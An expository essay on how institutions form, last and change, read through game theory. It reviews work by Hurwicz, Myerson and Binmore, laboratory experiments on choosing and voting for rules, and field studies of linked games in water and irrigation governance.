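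Let δ be the weight the elite gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping the absolute monarchy is worth 5/(1 − δ), and reform is worth 7 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 5 and 7 − 4δ, so the elite refuses to reform if δ is greater than 1/2. It refuses because it fears that the first change will lead to the second, although both groups would gain if the country could stop at a constitutional monarchy.

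The middle class could promise to stop there, but it would gain 3 a year by breaking the promise. A veto for the elite would work better. If both groups had to agree to any further change, the elite would block democracy, the middle class would block a return to absolute monarchy, and the reform would last. Having less power to change the rules later would therefore raise the middle class's payoff from 2 a year to 5.

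In this example the absolute monarchy is stable only because the constitutional monarchy is not. Acemoglu and colleagues generalise the point. When players are patient and their preferences do not form a cycle, an institution lasts if the people with power in it do not prefer another institution that would also last. So comparing a game with its neighbours, as Frey and Atkisson's focal player does, is not enough to tell whether people will leave it. That player can safely be short-sighted because no change of game takes away their control.

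### Illegal moves

The elite's veto helps only if the middle class respects it after taking power. In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz rejects the argument that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself, since nobody gains by departing from it alone. That argument considers only legal strategies, but people can also cheat. Hurwicz calls the game that includes every feasible strategy, legal or illegal, the true game. A rule holds only if people do better by obeying it in the true game.

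A fine of 2 for overgrazing turns the Prisoner's Dilemma between Ostrom's herders into Concord only if someone can make them pay it. If a herder can refuse, overgrazing still earns 11 or 0, and the true game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Under a strict standard of enforcement, every illegal strategy must be worse than some legal one, whatever other people do. Hurwicz thought this was too demanding, because people who normally obey the law may have good reason to break it when everyone else does. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, proposes a weaker standard, under which each player's best choices must be legal as long as everyone else obeys the law.

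Suppose two people each get 3 if both obey a rule and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that person gets 2 after being punished and the other gets 0. Each person does best by doing whatever the other does, so the rule fails the strict standard but passes Myerson's. The payoffs are ranked as in a Stag Hunt, so the same true game can support both order and lawlessness.

A larger true game can support many sets of rules. Myerson considers this realistic, because culture and tradition affect which institutions people have. Anyone could write a rival to the American constitution, but people who acted on it would face punishment for treason, because officials and citizens expect one another to uphold the existing one. They coordinate on the existing constitution because it stands out to all of them, which game theorists call a focal-point effect.

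Myerson also gives a reason to keep small games separate even within a large one. A chess player could grab the opponent's king, but doing so would ruin the player's reputation. This does not make chess an equilibrium of the larger game of life, because an equilibrium would specify every move of the chess game. The threat to the player's reputation only deters illegal moves, and the players still have to choose among the legal ones. A theorist who starts with one large game therefore needs a way to mark off smaller games inside it.

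### Who guards the guardians?

Punishment requires someone to carry it out, and that person can also cheat. The canal monitor gains only 0.2 units by working honestly, while the first farmer could take 5 units instead of 1.6 if the monitor allowed it. Any bribe between 0.2 and 3.4 units would make both of them better off. The arrangement was an equilibrium only because the game left out bribery.

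The farmers could hire a second monitor to watch the first, but then they would need a third to watch the second. Hurwicz suggests several ways to avoid an endless chain. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption. Some guardians are honest by conviction and have enough influence to restrain others. A few rules need no guardian, such as a ban on leaving a car park by the wrong exit when spikes there slash the tyres. Guards can also form a circle, in which the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches both the third and the treasure.

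The circle works in Hurwicz's example because he assumes that anyone being watched behaves honestly. He doesn't explain why the three guards wouldn't share the treasure. Carmona avoids the problem on the island by assuming that the guardian wants only one loaf per period, so has no reason to take more. Ostrom and Basurto describe a more practical arrangement in Nepal, where farmers on many canals take turns as the official guard. A guard who has to live with the next guard's decisions, and whose own crops depend on the canal, has some reason to do the job properly.

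Drawing on work by Gary Becker and George Stigler, Myerson argues that to keep a guardian honest, the job must be worth at least the gain from abusing it divided by the chance of being caught. If the canal monitor accepts a bribe of 1 unit instead of earning 0.2, the gain is 0.8. With a one-in-four chance of discovery and dismissal, the job must be worth at least 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 units in future pay, or 16 seasons of honest work at the current rate.

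High pay also makes people willing to buy such a job, so whoever makes the appointments can profit by falsely convicting officials and reselling their posts. Myerson's solution is for officials to witness one another's trials. A leader who cheats one of them then loses the trust of all the others, whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The chain of guardians ends in a group of privileged people who watch each other and would all lose if that trust broke down.

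For this reason, Myerson thinks a list of offices and powers does not fully describe a constitution. The description must also include who holds the offices at the start, or expects to, because those people have a reason to defend the constitution. A model of changing games would need to include them too. Adding a fine to the payoff table represents a real change only if someone in the new game gains by collecting the fine.

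### Breaking a rule to change it

Muthoo and Shepsle picture the true game as a tree with a branch for every possible move. An institution is what remains after people prune the forbidden branches, and someone breaks a rule by taking a pruned branch. People who dislike a rule can follow it anyway, revise it by an approved procedure, or break it.

In 1890, Democrats in the US House of Representatives obstructed the Republican majority by refusing to answer when the clerk called their names, so that too few members appeared to be present to do business. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, told the clerk to count them as present anyway. No rule allowed this, but the majority supported Reed and changed the rules several weeks later to permit it. Something similar happened in Britain's House of Commons in 1881, when the Speaker cut off a debate without authority and the House later gave Speakers the power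 to do so.

Neither Speaker had the right to choose the next game alone. Each made a move that the current rules prohibited, and the move became a new rule because the people who could have punished it chose not to. By Myerson's standard, the old rules were no longer enforceable. A model that allows only authorised changes would leave out this route to a new institution, as well as much more violent examples such as Julius Caesar's march on Rome, after which the Senate named him dictator.

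Muthoo and Shepsle avoid claiming that rule breaking always leads to reform or that reform requires it. Countries often amend their constitutions when no one has violated them, and legislatures sometimes keep rules that their members regularly break.

### Why old behaviour can survive a new rule

Even an accepted and enforced change of rules may leave behaviour as it was. Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026), in *Changing the Game*, study this with a game in which two players each choose an old technology or a new one:

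| | Other chooses old | Other chooses new |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses old | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Player chooses new | 1, 0 | 5, 5 |

The game has two equilibria: both players use the old technology, or both use the new one. Both would prefer the second, but a player who switches alone drops from a payoff of 3 to 1. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues assume status-quo inertia, meaning that people stay in the old equilibrium if it is still an equilibrium after a reform. Their first result, that an old equilibrium persists if it survives the reform, restates this assumption, so the paper does not show that inertia exists or how strong it is. It does work out which kinds of reform would overcome such inertia.

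They compare changing the payoffs with adding, deleting or replacing an action. A small subsidy for the new technology fails because switching alone still pays no more than 3. But the table also shows that any subsidy above 2 makes the new technology the better choice whatever the other player does. Once both players have switched, the government can stop paying, because inertia keeps them at the new equilibrium. If the government instead promised the subsidy only to a player who switches alone, both players would switch and it would never have to pay.

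Adding a third technology fails to remove the old equilibrium if a player who adopts it alone gets a payoff of 3 or less, but succeeds if the payoff is higher. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues contrast Windows Phone, which entered a market organised around two other systems, with Zelle, a payment service that worked inside the banking apps people already had. They offer these cases as illustrations, not tests of the theory.

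Deleting the old technology leaves both players with the new one. Deleting it for only one of them would be enough, because the other would then get 5 by switching and 0 by refusing. Replacing the old technology has a less certain outcome, since the players might not know whether to adopt its replacement or the new technology that was already available. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the game after the reform has only one equilibrium.

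They conclude that deletion and replacement can be much more effective than changing payoffs. The contrast is less sharp in Hurwicz's true game, because a government that bans the old technology usually leaves it physically available and changes the payoffs by punishing its use. In this game the expected punishment must exceed 2, or both players will keep using the old technology illegally. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the fine must exceed 4. A ban differs in kind from a fine only when it makes the old action physically impossible, for example by dismantling the machines.

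## Which rules do people choose when they can choose?

Every model of changing games needs an assumption about which games people prefer. Frey and Atkisson's selfish players, for example, look for stable games first, then predictable ones, and then games that give them high payoffs. Experimenters can check such assumptions by letting people play under different rules and choose between them. Zhong and colleagues did this with a small space of games built for the purpose. Other experimenters have let people move between groups with different rules, or vote on a rule for their own group.

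### Eight games and twelve comparisons

Each game in the experiment has two players with two choices each, and can be stable, efficient, fair, or any combination of these. A game is stable if it has exactly one Nash equilibrium. It is efficient if its payoffs add up to a high total, and Zhong and colleagues made their efficient games by doubling every payoff. It is fair if both players' payoffs add up to the same total across the four outcomes. Each feature can be present or absent, which gives eight games. Participants compared only the 12 pairs of games that differ in exactly one feature.

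The experimenters recruited 310 people online and paid them $9 an hour plus a bonus that depended on their payoffs. Each person played two games six times each, then chose one of them to play six more times. The computer picked the person's role at random in every round. Nine people had technical problems before they could choose, which left 301, or about 25 for each pair of games.

For ten of the twelve pairs, these are the shares of people who chose the game with the extra feature, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

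| Features both games had | Chose added stability | Chose added efficiency | Chose added fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% (22–65) | 86% (73–100) | 55% (38–72) |
| Stability | – | 81% (64–95) | 65% (43–83) |
| Efficiency | 50% (29–71) | – | 72% (55–86) |
| Fairness | 67% (52–84) | 88% (76–100) | – |
| Efficiency and fairness | 63% (45–82) | – | – |

(Another passage of the paper gives 55 per cent for adding fairness to an efficient game. It has exactly the same interval as the 55 per cent in the first row, so it is probably a copying error.)

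Efficiency is the only feature that people clearly wanted whatever else the game had, as might be expected when an efficient game paid twice as much for the same choices. Yet 14 per cent of people turned down the efficient game when neither game had any other feature, which suggests that some of them were choosing carelessly or had not understood the games. Zhong and colleagues recognise that doubling the payoffs may have exaggerated the preference for efficiency, and plan to multiply them by only 1.5 in future.

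They also conclude that fairness and stability become more attractive when a game already has certain other features. The observed differences are in that direction, but the groups were too small to establish the effect. The share choosing stability was 24 percentage points higher when both games were fair than when they had no features, but the margin of error on that difference, estimated from the two intervals, is about 27 points. The share choosing fairness was 17 points higher when both games were efficient, with a margin of about 23 points.

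### Why didn't people choose the games in which they cooperated most?

People cooperated 94 per cent of the time (90–97) in the game that was only stable, 56 per cent (49–62) in the game that was only efficient, and 49 per cent (43–56) in the game with no features. Across all eight games, the rate was between 89 and 95 per cent in the stable games and between 48 and 56 per cent in the others. Yet when the alternative was the game with no features, only 43 per cent of people chose the stable game, while 86 per cent chose the efficient one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that people's preferences between games will not necessarily lead them to cooperative institutions.

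The experimenters counted any outcome with a nonzero payoff as cooperative, so the cooperation rate measures how often people earned something, not how much they earned or whether they gave anything up for each other. If two of a game's four outcomes paid nothing, two players choosing at random would count as cooperating half the time.

We can't tell from the cooperation rates alone whether people made a mistake, because that also depends on how much cooperation is worth in each game. Suppose a cooperative outcome is worth 10 on average in both the stable game and the game with no features, and 20 in the efficient game. Players would then average 0.49 × 10 = 4.9 in the game with no features, 9.4 in the stable game and 11.2 in the efficient game. People would have been right to choose the efficient game, which gained them 6.3, but would have missed a gain of 4.5 by not choosing the stable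 one. If cooperative outcomes in the stable game were worth only about 5, however, people would have had no reason to choose it.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that six rounds may not have been enough for people to learn what each game was worth. They plan to compare six rounds with 15 to 20.

### Could a group get stuck?

Zhong and colleagues argue that the order of reforms matters. When a group adds stability first, support is 43 per cent for stability and 81 per cent for then adding efficiency. When it adds efficiency first, support is 86 per cent for efficiency and 50 per cent for then adding stability. They call this a possible institutional lock-in, because a group that already has an efficient game may see no reason to make it stable.

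By the paper's own figures, however, a group that decided by majority vote could reach the game with all three features by adding efficiency with 86 per cent support, then fairness with 72 per cent, and then stability with 63 per cent. A group that had to start with stability would be more likely to get stuck, because only 43 per cent would support that first step. But with about 25 people per comparison, neither 63 nor 43 per cent is clearly different from half.

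These paths combine the choices of different people, and no group followed any of them. Each participant made one choice, which affected only their own next six rounds. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about individual preferences but leaves out the aggregation rule.

### Does this contradict Binmore?

Zhong and colleagues borrow the economist Ken Binmore's idea that social development reflects a preference for stability first, efficiency second and fairness third. Their participants put efficiency first and showed no clear preference for stability on its own. This is only weak evidence against Binmore's theory, which is about how people play a game, not which game they choose.

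*The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) describes a social contract as the common understandings that let people coordinate on one equilibrium of a repeated "game of life". Police officers and judges are players too, so no one outside the game can enforce the contract, and only an equilibrium can last. The game has many equilibria, and Binmore thinks fairness evolved as a way to choose among them.

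Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* reproduces an example in which Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places. If they don't meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 6 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 40 | 44 | 46 |
| Eve | 36 | 36 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 22 | 18 | 8 | 0 |

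Meeting at place 1 is unstable because Adam would do better by staying away, and meeting at place 10 is unstable because Eve would. Staying apart is stable but inefficient. Eight places remain, and any move from one of them to another makes either Adam or Eve worse off. They can use a fairness norm to choose among these places. They meet at place 6, where each gets 24 more than by staying apart, if the norm requires equal gains, and at place 8 if it requires the largest total.

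Binmore's order is therefore a series of filters. Widerquist (2009), in *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, explains that only stable and efficient social contracts can succeed, and that people can then choose a fair one among these. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), Binmore expects efficient conventions to spread through cultural transmission and competition between groups. Unstable contracts would disappear even if nobody cared about stability, so the 43 per cent result does not contradict the theory.

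The word "stable" also means different things in the two works. In Binmore's Battle of the Sexes, Adam and Eve want to spend the evening together, but Adam prefers boxing and Eve prefers ballet. If they meet, the one at their favourite event gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get nothing. Both ways of meeting are equilibria, so Binmore counts both as stable. Zhong and colleagues would classify the game as unstable because it has two equilibria. If the couple meet repeatedly, they can take turns choosing the event and average 1.5 each, but people in the experiment could not easily arrange this because their roles changed at random. *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, which reports an earlier experiment, is closer to Binmore's meaning because it measures stability by how well one round's outcome predicts the next.

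The random roles may also explain why people showed little interest in fairness on its own. Binmore thinks people judge fairness by considering what they would agree to if they did not know which person they would be. The participants actually didn't know which role they would have next. Over many rounds, each would spend about half the time in the better role, so a selfish person had no reason to avoid an unfair game.

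The experiment only partly tests Frey and Atkisson's assumptions. Doubling every payoff leaves the ranks unchanged, so an efficient game and its inefficient version are the same ordinal game. Each player's four ranks always add up to 10, so every ordinal game is fair by the experiment's definition. Of efficiency, fairness and stability, only stability varies among Frey and Atkisson's 144 games, and their main result does not depend on the focal player caring about it.

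### Moving to a group that punishes

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach gave people much longer to learn in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006). They divided 84 people into sets of 12, and each set played a public goods game for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The computer multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend on each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

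In a group of 12, each contributed token returns only 1.6/12, or about 0.13, to the member who contributed it. A member who keeps all 20 tokens therefore ends up about 17.3 tokens better off than if they had contributed them. If the other 11 members together spend six tokens on punishing that member, they take away 18, which is more than the gain. But each of them would prefer that someone else spend the tokens.

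The share of people who chose the group with sanctions rose from 37 per cent in the first round to 93 per cent in the last. By then, members of that group contributed an average of 19.3 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the maximum of 52 that each gets when everyone contributes everything and nobody spends anything on sanctions. Those in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

Members of the group with sanctions earned less at first, averaging about 37 tokens a round before round 5, compared with 43 in the other group. They moved ahead only later. If people had tried each group for a few rounds and then made one final choice, as in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, many would probably have chosen the group that was worse in the long run. This supports the suggestion that six rounds were too few. People in the 2006 experiment also saw the average earnings in both groups, so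 they could learn from others' success without trying the sanctions themselves.

In 2023, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). By the last round, the share of people choosing sanctions ranged from 64 per cent in Oxford to 97 per cent in Zurich. Contributions were much higher with sanctions in all seven laboratories. The full result held in five of them, but in Oxford and Warsaw the group with sanctions did not earn significantly more in the last round. The initial reluctance did not reappear. Between 53 and 69 per cent of people chose sanctions in the first round, although sanctions again reduced earnings at first. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution that punishment might not win if it cost more or if the groups were larger, since they tested only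 the original cost and group size.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave a similar choice to language models. Seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds with the payoffs of the 2006 experiment. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B became increasingly cooperative. Llama contributed the most, averaging 18.7 tokens, and chose sanctions more than 99 per cent of the time. The other models were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. o1-mini increasingly defected and left the group with sanctions, while o3-mini on its low and medium settings kept contributing roughly the same amount. The contributions of o1-preview and of o3-mini on its high setting went up and down, but the researchers ran each of these only once. All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people had done the opposite.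 The experiment took place in early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Voting for a fine

It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation in the 2006 experiment came from the sanctions. People who chose the group with sanctions contributed 13 tokens in the first round, before anyone could punish them, compared with 7 in the other group. They may have feared punishment, or cooperative people may have been more likely to join that group.

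Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way to separate the effect of a rule from the kind of people who choose it. They put 276 students into groups of four. In each round, students played a Prisoner's Dilemma with a random member of their group. After ten rounds, they voted on whether to fine anyone who defected while the other player cooperated. The payoffs to a player were:

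| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 50 | 10 |
| Player defects, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| Player defects, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

The fine swaps each player's top two ranks, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. This change takes two swaps in Frey and Atkisson's space. Even with the fine, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the other player's chance of cooperating is more than 30/32, or about 94 per cent.

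Binmore (2006) remarks in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* that nearly everyone ends up defecting after playing the Prisoner's Dilemma about ten times for money. Cooperation among the students likewise fell from 32 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the tenth. Even so, only 53 per cent voted for the fine, and the rest voted to keep the Prisoner's Dilemma. A student who expected everyone to go on defecting had nothing to gain from the fine. Students who had cooperated more in the first ten rounds were more likely to vote for it.

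After the vote, the computer chose at random whether to count a group's votes. If it did, the majority won, and the computer broke any ties. Otherwise, the computer chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether their group's votes had counted, but not how many people had voted each way. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and were playing the same game, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it.

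Among students who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round if their group had chosen it, compared with 58 per cent if the computer had imposed it. Whether the group or the computer had chosen the fine made almost no difference among students who had voted against it (41 and 42 per cent). When there was no fine, cooperation also did not depend on which of them had made the decision.

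In groups whose votes counted, cooperation was about 55 percentage points higher with the fine than without it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 8 per cent of this gap to differences between the people in the two sets of groups, 66 per cent to the fine itself, and 26 per cent to the group's choice of it. These shares are rough estimates, because some of the comparisons involve as few as 17 students. Among groups with tied votes, cooperation over the remaining rounds was 52 per cent with a chosen fine and 44 per cent with an imposed one, but there were only 11 such groups, too few to settle whether choosing the fine raises cooperation.

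People may cooperate more after a successful vote because they learn that others in their group are willing to cooperate. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this with another 148 students. The computer usually imposed the fine, but some students learned that at least two people in their group had voted for it. Among these students, 62.5 per cent of those who had voted for the fine themselves cooperated, well below the 82 per cent. The researchers estimate that information about the votes accounts for only about a fifth of the effect. They suggest that choosing a rule together may strengthen a norm of cooperation or help people coordinate.

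A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, gives some support to the idea about coordination. It confirmed the effect in the 2010 data with a new method, but found no effect in an experiment where people worked at a task and had nothing to coordinate, because their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. In a Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player should cooperate only if the other player is very likely to, so anything that makes cooperation seem more likely can change what people do.

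These results are a problem for models like Frey and Atkisson's, in which players play a game the same way however they reached it. Students in the same Stag Hunt cooperated 72 per cent of the time in the first round if their group had chosen it, and 50 per cent if the computer had. A group may also stay in a bad game when it could leave. Of the 38 groups whose votes counted, 20 stayed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, eight of them because the computer broke a tie that way.

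## Can real institutions be described as linked games?

People in a town or a river basin take part in many interactions at once, and nobody writes the payoff table for them as a researcher does in an experiment. In *The Local Community as an Ecology of Games*, Norton Long (1958) described a town as a collection of games such as banking, newspaper publishing and contracting, each with its own goals, roles and strategies. A banker needs the help of politicians and newspapermen to do well at banking, and they need the banker's help to do well at politics and publishing. Nobody governs the whole town, but the games together keep it working in ways that no player intended.

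Long's games have no payoffs or equilibria. Cornwell, Curry and Schwirian point out in *Revisiting Norton Long's Ecology of Games* (2003) that researchers rarely used the idea empirically because it was mainly qualitative. Some researchers have since made it measurable by recording who takes part in which games. Others have modelled the games themselves and traced how they affect each other.

### A hundred forums around one bay

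In *Governing Institutional Complexity* (2013), Mark Lubell turned Long's picture into a theory of government. In his framework, a policy game is a group of actors, such as agencies, cities and environmental organisations, who take part in one process for making collective decisions. An actor often takes part in several games, and a decision in one can help or harm the others.

Lubell, Robins and Wang (2014) mapped the water policy games around San Francisco Bay in *Network structure and institutional complexity in an ecology of water management games*. In 2008 they asked people to name up to three planning forums they had taken part in, and who else had been there. From 167 responses they assembled a network of 387 actors and more than 100 forums and other institutions. Half or more of the actors appeared in only one of these, while eight state and federal agencies had more than 20 links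 each. One regional water plan had more than 80 participants, but the survey probably exaggerates its importance because the researchers started their list of people to survey with that plan's participants.

Lubell and colleagues could not measure payoffs, so they looked for signs of them in the shape of the network. Ramiro Berardo and John Scholz had suggested that actors who only need to coordinate, as in a Stag Hunt, do well with a few central members who spread information. Actors who are tempted to defect, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, do better if they meet the same partners in several forums, because a city that breaks a promise in one can suffer for it in another. Around the bay, these overlapping memberships differed most from what the statistical models predicted, and Lubell and colleagues consider this consistent with the need to solve cooperation problems. But two agencies may also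 keep meeting because their legal duties overlap, so the network is weak evidence about which games they were playing.

### When one setting shapes another

Ostrom calls a setting in which people interact under rules an action situation. A researcher describes it by listing the participants, their positions, the actions open to them, what they know, and the possible outcomes with their costs and benefits. McGinnis (2011) explains in *Networks of Adjacent Action Situations in Polycentric Governance* that an action situation is looser than a game, since participants may calculate badly, follow norms, or change the rules while interacting.

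McGinnis calls two action situations adjacent if the outcome of one helps to determine the participants, choices, payoffs or other components of the other. For example, a legislature and a fishery are adjacent if the legislature sets the catch limit. Adjacent situations need not resemble each other, unlike neighbouring games in the table of 2×2 games. *Linking action situations* (Kimmich, 2013) distinguishes four types of link: the same people may take part in both situations, or one situation may supply the other with information, a rule, or something physical such as water.

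McGinnis's simplest example is the Maine lobster fishery, where local "harbor gangs" claim stretches of water near the shore and cut the traps of outsiders. James Acheson and Roy Gardner had modelled this as a game between two bays. Fishers can stay in their own bay or also fish in the other, where the locals can ignore them or cut their traps. Where fishers live close together and can easily defend their bay, nobody invades. In a large enough bay, defence takes more effort than it is worth, so anyone can fish. Under some conditions in between, the locals fight and everyone loses.

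The fishers also had a rule that anyone who caught an egg-bearing lobster should cut a V-shaped notch in her tail and return her to the sea, so that others would not keep her. They enforced it with boycotts and later persuaded the state to make it law. But the state never recognised their territories, and cutting traps is still illegal. By 2011, more fishers were going to court when they lost traps. Lawsuits make defence more expensive, which in the two-bay model pushes a territory towards open access. The legislature and the courts are both adjacent to the fishery, but the legislature strengthened the notching rule while the courts threatened to undo the territorial one.

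McGinnis represents these links in diagrams and admits it is not obvious how to measure such a network. Most later work has stayed informal. Kimmich (2025), in *Shared expectations and connected games in economic resource governance*, reports that a 2022 review found 23 empirical studies of linked action situations, only three of which used game models.

### Pumps and power in Andhra Pradesh

Christian Kimmich's own research is about farmers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who irrigate with electric pumps. Typically, 15 to 30 pumps share one transformer (Müller et al., 2016). Poor pumps lower the quality of the power for everyone connected, and motors burn out. Better pumps would help, and so would capacitors, which are small, inexpensive devices that keep voltage and current in balance. Yet *Social dimensions of agricultural technology adoption* (Kimmich, 2012) reports that only 10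 per cent of 305 farmers surveyed used a capacitor and 37 per cent used a pump built to the national standard.

Kimmich explains this with a two-farmer game. The numbers are yearly repair costs in rupees, so lower is better, and Farmer 1's cost comes first.

| | Farmer 2 invests | Farmer 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer 1 invests | both far below 6,000 | above 6,300; 6,000 |
| Farmer 1 does not | 6,000; above 6,300 | 6,000; 6,000 |

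Better equipment works only if enough farmers on the same transformer use it, and a farmer who invests alone has more burn-outs than before. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt, and the farmers are in the worse one.

Kimmich gives no exact figure for the cost if both farmers invest. Suppose it is 3,000, and that investing alone costs 6,300. A farmer who invests then saves 3,000 if the other does too and loses 300 otherwise, so investing is worthwhile if the other is more than 9 per cent likely to invest. The required likelihood rises with the number of farmers who must invest. If 17 farmers share the transformer and all of them must invest, each of the other 16 must be about 86 per cent likely to do so, assuming they decide independently. The figure is lower if fewer farmers are enough, as in Kimmich's fuller model. Kimmich reports that 85 per cent of 234 surveyed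 farmers did not know what others on the same grid were doing.

Kimmich and Villamayor Tomás (2019), in *Assessing Action Situation Networks*, place the pump game in a network of seven:

| Game | Players | What happens now |
|---|---|---|
| Pump quality | farmers on one transformer | too few invest together to improve the power |
| Learning | farmers and their acquaintances | each waits for someone else to try first |
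| Use of capacity | farmers on one transformer | too many pumps, so the voltage is low |
| Collusion | farmers and utility staff | staff let some farmers connect without paying |
| Provision of capacity | farmers and the utility | farmers avoid the fee, and the utility adds too little capacity |
| Groundwater | farmers | they drill deeper as the water table falls |
| Subsidies | political parties | each promises cheap electricity to win votes |

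A change in one game can affect others that its players were not thinking about. When farmers drill deeper wells, they need stronger pumps, which overload the transformer. Capacitors and standard pumps do not work properly at the resulting low voltage, so farmers no longer gain from investing in them together. They then keep their inefficient pumps, which use still more of the transformer's capacity. The poor power supply also makes farmers unwilling to pay more for electricity, which helps keep the subsidies in place.

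What people do in the groundwater game changes the payoffs in the pump game. Unlike in Frey and Atkisson's model, nobody has to choose the new pump game or even notice it. The change resembles the move from a rich meadow to a poor one in a stochastic game, except that actions in a different game cause it, and some of that game's players may be on a different transformer.

Kimmich and Villamayor Tomás describe four combinations of solved games that would let farmers invest successfully. In all four, farmers learn to adopt equipment together and have enough electrical capacity. In one, the utility and its staff supply that capacity by ending collusion and adding transformers. In another, farmers limit their own electricity use. In a third, farmers stop the race for groundwater, so the existing capacity is enough. In the fourth, farmers limit their electricity use and also pay for each unit.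 Since limiting use succeeds with or without this charge, price reform makes no difference to whether farmers can coordinate, although it might still reduce water use.

The game about the use of capacity is linked to four others, the most of any game, but it is not necessarily the best place to start. Adding capacity costs much more than teaching farmers to invest together, and it could also speed up the loss of groundwater. These conclusions depend on the researchers' understanding of the case, because the four combinations are proposals, not records of what villages did.

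### Which game is it?

An observer who sees the same outcome every year can infer, at most, that neither player would gain by switching alone. Any given outcome is an equilibrium in 144 of the 576 payoff tables for two players with two choices each, so all 144 would fit the observation. To narrow them down, the observer has to know how the players rank outcomes that do not occur.

Bruns suggests comparing what happens when everyone cooperates with what happens when nobody does. For the four games that Bruns links together, two questions are enough:

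| | Joint defection is the worst outcome for both | Joint defection is not the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Joint cooperation is the best outcome for both | Concord | Stag Hunt |
| Joint cooperation is not the best | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |

In the pump game, joint defection is not the worst outcome, because a lone investor pays more. So whether the game is a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what happens to a farmer who doesn't invest when everyone else does. Kimmich and Villamayor Tomás argue from how the grid works that this farmer's own pump would suffer, so he would have no temptation to defect. They may well be right, but so few farmers had capacitors that nobody had seen all the farmers on one transformer using them.

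The survey evidence is inconclusive. Capacitor owners reported somewhat more motor burn-outs than other farmers, but fewer burn-outs of the shared transformer. This fits the claim that lone investors do badly, but it would also fit a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an investor takes a private loss for a shared benefit. Some farmers may have bought capacitors because their motors kept burning out, in which case the difference in motor burn-outs is weak evidence of the capacitors' effect. A more direct test would be to fit capacitors to every pump on one transformer, then disconnect a single capacitor.

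If the game is a Stag Hunt, farmers need to start using capacitors together and can then be left alone, since nobody gains by stopping. If it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, somebody has to keep enforcing their use. The state's electricity regulator ordered better equipment in 2002, but farmers mostly did not adopt it. Partial compliance could even put people off, because the farmers who obeyed would have more burn-outs than those who did not.

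Even the right diagnosis would not show how to get farmers to start together. Müller and colleagues tested a version of the pump problem in a field experiment. Having one person lead by example did not solve it, but participants coordinated better in smaller groups and when success paid more.

Researchers who know a case well can also find it hard to classify. Kimmich and Villamayor Tomás describe collusion as a coordination game and the provision of capacity as a dilemma in their text, but their table of results reverses the labels. Both descriptions are plausible, because the label depends on whom the observer counts as a player. A farmer and an official who exchange favours are coordinating with each other but also defecting on everyone else who uses the transformer.

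### A smaller set of games

Bruns and Kimmich try to make classification easier by starting with games in which every outcome is either good or bad for each player. They call these games archetypes and sort them by whose choices determine each player's payoff.

| Archetype | A gets a good outcome if | B gets a good outcome if |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A chooses well for A | B chooses well for B |
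| Exchange | B helps | A helps |
| Coordination | their choices match | their choices match |
| Help | A chooses well for A | B's choice matches A's |
| Favours | A's choice matches B's | A helps |
| Gift | A chooses well for A | A does the same thing |
| Win–lose | A chooses well for A | A does the opposite |
| Conflict | their choices match | their choices differ |

A mask that protects only other people is an example of exchange, since each person's safety depends on what the other wears. A has all the power in both the gift and win–lose games. B does well in the gift game and badly in the win–lose game only because A wants different things in each. A farmer at the head of a canal could be A in either game, depending on whether the ditch that suits that farmer also carries water to the next field.

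More detailed games appear when players start to distinguish between two good outcomes or two bad ones. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Chicken and Concord all develop from exchange in this way, because in each game a player's two best outcomes are the ones where the other player cooperates. An observer could probably find out whose choices matter to whom by asking people, which is easier than getting them to rank every outcome. But their answers would not show whether the game is a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the remedy for the pumps depends on which it is.

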